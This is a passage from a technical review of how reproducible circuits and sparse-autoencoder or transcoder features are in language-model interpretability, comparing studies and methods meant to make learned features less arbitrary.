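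A task in which the model must name a later year gives better evidence. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 had only three edges in common, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues do not claim that this instability proves non-identifiability. Some of the instability could come from small samples or the approximation, and more data or better estimates might remove that part.

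### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied more choices at once, using GPT-2 small and the same task of completing a story with the right name. Each circuit is a set of connections, or edges, among the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, drawn from 32,491 possible edges. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The combinations differed in how they scored and ablated edges, which prompts they sampled, how they worded and corrupted those prompts, how they evaluated a circuit, and how strict the threshold was. Fewer than half of them, 7,561, produced a circuit.

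The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap with a circuit of 10,000 by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of it. The sizes that Mahale lists imply that 47% of all pairs differed too much in size to overlap by more than 4%. The median is therefore weak evidence that different analyses find different mechanisms.

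Mahale's other measure is more informative. It uses a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse or spread out. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, for 41% of circuits, was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, for 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

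Differences in circuit size inflate this result too. Among circuits of equal size, only 27% of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits therefore carry information about the model, but two reasonable analyses would still often place the behaviour in different parts of it.

Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if all researchers agreed on one setting:

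| Setting held constant | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to evaluate a circuit | 59.4% |
| How to ablate edges | 70.1% |
| How to score edges | 70.2% |
| Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

The random seed in the last row only selects prompts and does not affect training. The row is consistent with the finding that resampling changes many edges, because it concerns broad statements about a circuit, and the other settings in the comparison change far more than the prompts do.

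Mahale checked whether two circuits tend to be right about the same prompts, and found hardly more agreement than their accuracy alone would produce. This is evidence against the idea that these circuits are different descriptions of the same computation. However, the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so for them the test may mostly compare noise. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

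### Learned and fixed units compared

The studies differ in what they changed and in what they counted:

| Study | Units | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | SAE latents | SAE seed | 0.22 of the graph recovered by one-to-one matching, 0.57 by sparse maps |
| Parekh | Transcoder latents | Pruning thresholds | Average edge overlap of 0.13 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Model components | Sample of prompts | Average edge overlap of 0.56 |
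| Mahale | Heads and MLPs | Several analysis settings | Median edge overlap of 0.04 |

These figures are not comparable enough to rank the sources of instability. Li measured how much of one graph can be rebuilt from another, while the other three counted shared edges, and the counts of Parekh and Mahale depend heavily on circuit size. The difference between the results for fixed units and learned units cannot be attributed to the dictionary either, because the methods also differ. For example, an attribution graph for a single prompt does not average over prompts, so it avoids one of the main problems with attribution patching.

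The results for fixed units show that circuits can differ greatly even when no dictionary is used. If two circuits made of latents share few edges, non-unique features might be the cause, but so might the thresholds, the prompts, the scoring method, or the presence of several sufficient pathways in the network.

To measure how much of the disagreement between circuits comes from the features, a study would have to retrain only the dictionary and hold the network, prompts, attribution method and circuit size constant. It could then change only the thresholds, with the dictionary fixed, and compare the two effects on the same scale. It would also need to compare groups of latents and their effects on the output, because one-to-one matching can count a mere change of basis as a different circuit. Li has done part of this for a single step between two layers, but nobody has yet measured the features'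 contribution for complete circuits.

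## Methods for making the features less arbitrary

Researchers have tried to reduce the ambiguity by changing how they choose the units of a circuit. Some methods remove only a small part of it, such as the arbitrary sign of a latent. Others use units that the network already has instead of a learned dictionary.

### Signed latents and less overlap

Nelson and colleagues used their uniqueness theory to derive three changes to the TopK SAE. They call the result an identifiable SAE.

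The first change lets latents take negative values, which removes the need for pairs of opposite directions. The new SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values.

The second change penalises overlap between latents that compete for the same input. If $D_S$ contains the decoder columns of a set $S$ of latents, all of length one, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(D_S^\top D_S)^2\right] - 1.$$

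It is zero for perpendicular columns and 0.5 for columns 45 degrees apart. For each input, $S$ contains the $2k$ latents with the largest values before sparsification, which are the active latents and those that came closest to being active.

The third change replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

The experiments used SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. In the table, dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched decoder columns. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either. Each row adds one change to the row above.

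| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary agreement | Artificial data: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: dictionary agreement | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Signed latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

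The full method is almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data made of sparse combinations of 4,096 random directions. On Pythia, it reconstructs best but is the least reproducible method, slightly below the plain TopK SAE. Signed latents alone account for most of the reconstruction gain on Pythia. On the image model DINOv2, the overlap penalty gave the highest code overlap (0.59, against 0.52 for TopK), but the multi-step encoder again lowered it.

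Nelson and colleagues attribute the multi-step encoder's poor result to the optimiser. Another possible reason is that real activations are not sparse combinations of any set of 4,096 directions. A more flexible encoder would then have more ways to fit them, and nothing would make two runs arrive at the same one.

Even the best score on Pythia leaves large differences between runs. With 40 active latents in each run, an overlap of 0.63 means that about 31 match, compared with about 23 for the plain TopK SAE. The remaining nine would be different nodes in an attribution graph.

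### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Ordinary training does not fix how a latent's encoder row relates to its decoder column. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require their dot product to be one for every latent, because this must hold when a single latent reconstructs a nonzero activation $x$ exactly. If that latent has encoder row $e$ and decoder column $d$, then $x = (e \cdot x)\,d$. So $x$ is a multiple of $d$, and substituting that multiple for $x$ in the equation gives $e \cdot d = 1$.

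In ordinary SAEs the dot products fall into two groups, one near one and the other near zero. Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents with dot products near zero are artefacts of training. The evidence for this is moderate. The dot product correlates at 0.65 with how closely another dictionary reproduces the latent, but only at 0.32 with how well an automated description predicts the latent's activity. Using cosine similarity, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* also finds two clearly separate groups, and it does not count latents with a cosine below 0.1 as alive.

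To impose the constraint, the method trains a free vector $a$ for each latent and computes the encoder row from it:

$$e = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d.$$

For $d = (1,0)$ and $a = (0.4, 0.3)$, this gives $e = (1, 0.3)$. The part of $a$ perpendicular to $d$ remains unconstrained.

About 20% of latents in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead, meaning they never fired, and aligned training reduced this to nearly zero. On Gemma 2 2B, pairs of aligned TopK SAEs were also more alike than pairs of ordinary ones throughout training. Part of this increase in similarity may come from the drop in dead latents, which are unlikely to point in the same direction in two runs.

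The constraint removes less rotational freedom than Brzozowski and Chung's argument suggests, because it fixes only one number per latent. For example, the earlier dictionaries $f$ and $g$ differ by a 45-degree rotation. If each latent reads the same direction that it writes, every dot product is one in both dictionaries, so the constraint does not distinguish between them.

It does not rule out absorption either. In the "lion" example, the general latent writes $p$ and reads $p - c$, and the "lion" latent writes $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and can read $\sqrt2\,c$. For each latent, the dot product of the read and write directions is exactly one.

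### Archetypal SAEs and their starting point

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) grouped the activations with k-means, a clustering method, and required every decoder column to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version allows a correction of limited length to be added to each average. This keeps the columns close to real data, and they reported that dictionaries from different runs agreed better.

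In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute this agreement to the decoders' shared starting point. All runs use the same cluster centres, and each decoder column begins exactly at one of them, so two runs start training with identical decoders and differ only in their encoders and the order of the data. The ordinary SAEs used for comparison start from different random decoders.

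To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting decoder and left it unconstrained. Distance here is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched columns:

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57% | 0.200 | 94% |
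| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54% | 0.170 | 76% |
| Ordinary, cluster-centre start | 0.068 | 57% | 0.112 | 91% |

The shared start produces more agreement without the constraint than with it, and the constraint makes reconstruction worse.

They also started archetypal SAEs from different random mixtures of the centres. After 50 million tokens, the distance between two runs fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17. This experiment matched each column to its nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one. They call this convergence from different starts "stabilization", and distinguish it from "stability", which is only agreement at the end.

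These experiments are convincing evidence that the shared starting point explains the reported agreement. They are weaker evidence that the constraint never helps, because they cover one layer of one small language model and one class of images, with no search over settings. Constrained columns might also learn more slowly, so longer training could change the comparison. A standard starting point also makes it easier for groups that use it to compare their latents.

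Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem, with cosine similarity itself. If all activations share a large average vector, directions that include it have high cosine similarity even when their other components are unrelated. The vectors $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but after subtracting their shared part $(3,0,0)$ it is zero. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation first. Fel and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that would have subtracted the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code. They subtracted the mean in their own experiments in the table, so this problem does not affect their conclusion about the starting point.

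### Putting latents in order

Another approach is to require the first latents in a dictionary to reconstruct as much as possible on their own. Matryoshka SAEs do this for a few large blocks of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues report that *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) imposes a full order on the latents, and that this improves agreement between runs.

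Ordering the latents can remove the freedom to rotate them. Suppose activations fill a plane, with a variance of 4 in the horizontal direction and 1 in the vertical. Two perpendicular signed latents reconstruct every point exactly, however we rotate them. If the first latent must also reconstruct the points as well as it can alone, it has to lie along the horizontal axis, where it leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, compared with 2.5 at 45 degrees and 4 along the vertical. If the two variances are equal, every direction does equally well and the order doesn't fix the rotation. The order also favours directions with large variance, whether or not they correspond to properties that the network uses.

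Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, in which the strongest few latents on each input must reconstruct it without the rest. With 64 active latents on GPT-2, 2.8% of latents were unstable and 71.6% were stable, compared with 9.8% and 52.2% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Variance explained fell modestly, from 89.2% to 87.6%. The improvement in stability is one of the larger ones from a change to a single training run.

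### Combining several runs

Researchers can also train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder columns of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates using the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, and estimated how often each remaining column reappears across seeds. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible columns and trained it briefly.

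With a modest number of source runs, most latents in the new dictionary were stable. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard SAE benchmarks. A dictionary built from the least reproducible columns did much worse, even after further training, and one built from randomly selected columns fell in between.

A dictionary can therefore be stable without reconstructing activations less well, at least when several training runs are feasible. But the method selects latents for agreement across runs, which partly guarantees its high stability score. The further training is more informative because it moved some latents towards less reproducible directions. These directions evidently help to reconstruct the activations, so a dictionary that excludes them to increase agreement loses some reconstruction quality.

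The pooled dictionary also contains any mistake that all the source runs share. If the "lion" feature absorbs "starts with L" in every run, pooling keeps that flawed "lion" feature because it recurs.

### Training on the network's outputs

The methods so far depend only on activations, which give little information about how the network uses them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs to preserve the network's predictions. They replaced the real activation in GPT-2 small with the SAE's output, and used a loss that combines the resulting change in next-token probabilities with the usual L1 penalty.

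These end-to-end SAEs needed far fewer active latents. At layer 6, three SAEs that disturbed the predictions by similar amounts had the following averages:

| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Similar across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69 | 26,000 | Yes |
| The network's output | 28 | 22,000 | No |
| The output and all later layers | 37 | 15,000 | Yes |

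Training on the output alone made the features more arbitrary, probably because many different activations lead to the same output. Suppose the later layers read only the first coordinate of an activation. A latent that writes $(1, c)$ has the same effect on the output for every $c$, so training on the output cannot determine $c$. Braun and colleagues found that activations after the output-only SAE differed a lot from the original ones in every later layer, although the predictions were similar.

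Adding a penalty for errors in the later layers restored the agreement between seeds and kept most of the reduction in active latents. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. This version is more useful for circuits, because a circuit is supposed to describe how the network reaches its output as well as the output itself.

### A network with known units

A transcoder also learns from the computation, since it has to predict an MLP's output from its input. Testing whether this leads to better features requires a network whose units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one in *Sparse Transformer*.

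The model has five layers and is trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step lets only eight of them be active for each token. The output of an MLP is therefore exactly the sum of eight known directions, each multiplied by a positive number. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model given only a description of a neuron predicted whether it was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

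Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP, giving each the correct number of latents and of active latents. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE's decoder. Unrelated directions would reach about 0.24 in a space of this size. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. It still did better when they changed the number of active latents or the method of enforcing sparsity. They used three seeds for each setting.

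The SAE's result is remarkable because the data satisfy its assumptions so well. Every activation is a sparse, non-negative, noiseless combination of the right number of directions. With eight active latents in 256 dimensions, almost any dictionary should also satisfy the spark condition. The problem is therefore more likely to come from training or the encoder than from different dictionaries fitting the data equally well.

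Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reconstruct well with convenient directions that the network does not use, while a transcoder must imitate the computation. A simpler, complementary explanation involves the encoder. The network selects its eight neurons in one step from the MLP's input, so a transcoder can copy that step exactly. An SAE receives only the sum of the eight output directions and may be unable to separate them in one step.

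These results favour transcoders as the source of nodes, but an average of 0.71 is barely above the usual threshold for a match. The test also gives transcoders an advantage, because the MLP is built like one. An ordinary MLP may not have a set of sparse units to recover.

### Neurons instead of latents

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* suggests that ordinary MLPs do have some. It counts a transcoder latent as a copy of a neuron if it both reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as that neuron. The models it studies have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so each neuron counts as two units with different reading directions.

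For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the authors trained two TopK transcoders from different seeds at each of five sizes. A latent counts as shared if the other run has one whose encoder and decoder directions both match it with a cosine above 0.7:

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared across seeds | Shared and copies of neurons | Share of all activations due to shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 30% |
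| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 14% |

Copies of neurons make up more than half of the shared latents at every size except the largest, where they are just under half. The largest transcoder has 22,000 shared latents, which is close to the number of signed neurons in the layer, 20,480. Increasing the number of latents about thirtyfold only slightly more than doubles the number of shared ones, so their share of the dictionary falls from about 30% to about 2%. Larger transcoders therefore mostly add latents that another run would not find. At the largest size, 86% of the activations in one run come from latents without a match in the other.

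The copies of neurons also seem to describe the MLP better than the other latents do. The study compares how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small changes in the input, on a scale where 1 means the responses are proportional. The whole transcoder scores about 0.3, and so do the copies alone. All the other latents together score about 0.05.

The instability of the other latents may be partly due to training. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder directions of latents that were not copies had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, and many had hardly moved. If latents barely move, two runs with different starting values will disagree, whatever further training would produce. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents in use did move away from their starting values. The study also found a substantial number of shared JumpReLU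 latents that are not copies of neurons, so the results in the table may not hold for other designs.

Starting the encoder at the neurons' own directions raised the share of latents whose encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron's direction from 11% to 92%. This helps if one wants latents that correspond to neurons, but it raises the same objection as the archetypal SAEs. The final directions reflect the starting directions, so their agreement with the neurons is not independent evidence that neurons are the right units.

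A more direct approach drops the transcoder and uses the neurons themselves, keeping roughly the 50 largest activations for each token. With an extra trained linear map on the output, these pruned neurons preserved Gemma's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP's output less well. The neurons are already part of the model, so they don't depend on how a dictionary was trained.

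Neurons are not always good units for an explanation. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active at layer 22. A transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Across 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent for each phrase responded most strongly to that phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none.

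Korznikov and colleagues show how such mixtures could arise. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192 neurons. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated patterns. Neurons in an ordinary network are uniquely defined, but each may combine many of the features that researchers want to separate.

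### Sparse weights and parts of the weights

Researchers can avoid some of this mixing by controlling how the network is trained. *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trains transformers in which most weights are zero, which gives compact circuits. Sparse weights also remove the freedom to rotate, because a rotation fills in zeros that training favors. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the weight row $(1,0)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$. If the matrices that read and write the residual stream are sparse, even the residual stream gets preferred axes.

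Training a network to be sparse reduces its capacity. Korznikov and colleagues, whose method makes the activations sparse rather than the weights, estimated from 35 small models that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Neither their method nor training with sparse weights can explain a network already trained in the usual way. Training the sparse network again from another seed might also give different units.

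For existing networks, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split up the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each part reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. They train the parts so that the network needs as few of them as possible on each input. Because the parts must add up to the real weights, they have less freedom than a dictionary to describe patterns that exist only in the data.

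The sum is still not unique. Suppose $W$ is the two-dimensional identity matrix. With the earlier directions,

$$W = f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top = g_1 g_1^\top + g_2 g_2^\top.$$

For the input $(1,0)$, the first version needs only one part and the second needs both, while the reverse is true for an input along $g_1$. The choice between them therefore depends on the inputs, as with an SAE, and researchers still have to decide how strongly to require sparsity.

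### Reporting subspaces or clusters

If two runs produce different directions in the same subspace, as seems to happen with the unstable latents in GPT-2, one can report the subspace without specifying directions within it.

Treating a whole subspace as one node removes the ambiguity within it but loses detail. The subspace in GPT-2 has several hundred dimensions, far too many for one node in a readable circuit. In the extreme case, a single node covering the whole activation space would be perfectly reproducible but explain nothing. Useful groups would have to be much smaller, perhaps latents that tend to be active together, as in Bhalla and colleagues' work on days and colours. But then the researcher has to choose a rule for grouping latents, and different runs may produce different groups.

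Researchers may also be able to find individual features inside a shared subspace. In artificial data where 20 features lay in one plane, Gerasimov and colleagues selected the inputs with exactly one active unstable latent and clustered the part of each input that the stable latents did not explain. This recovered some of the 20 original directions, which the SAEs had mostly missed.

### Does agreement mean that features are real?

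Most of these methods use agreement between runs as a measure of success. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "bare minimum", since runs that disagree cannot all be right. But runs can also agree on a mistake, and how this happens affects which method to choose.

Two dictionaries trained with the same seed and data order agree perfectly, even if both are bad, so agreement alone does not show that the features are good. Runs that share a set of cluster centres have a milder form of this problem. To guard against it, Brzozowski and Chung recommend starting runs far apart and checking that they move closer together.

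Convergence across seeds shows that the data and the training objective determine which features an SAE learns, but the features that best satisfy the objective can still be wrong. This is why the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with too few active latents learned mixtures of features. Training SAEs with more seeds would not expose the mistake if they all learned the same mixtures.

An L1 penalty can produce agreement in a similar way, because it always favours the code with the smaller L1 norm, even if the network used a different one. The L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 were more stable than the TopK SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well, and the part they failed to reconstruct might contain the features that are hard to find consistently.

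The end-to-end SAEs give the clearest evidence from a language model that two training objectives can each produce a reproducible list of features, and that these lists can differ. Ordinary SAEs learned similar latents across seeds, and so did those trained on the output and all later layers. But Braun and colleagues found a separate group of latents in the second type that had no close counterpart in the first.

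Agreement is still somewhat informative, because it separated the trained GPT-2 from the one with random weights when automated descriptions could not do so reliably. But a latent with low stability may still be meaningful. In the artificial data, the 20 features in the plane were real and still rarely reappeared.

Agreement between methods with different biases is better evidence that a feature is not arbitrary than agreement between seeds. For example, a transcoder that starts from random weights still learns copies of many of the MLP's neurons, even though it trains only on the layer's inputs and outputs. An even more direct test would be to train many transcoders on the Sparse Transformer and check whether the latents that recur are also the ones that match its neurons.
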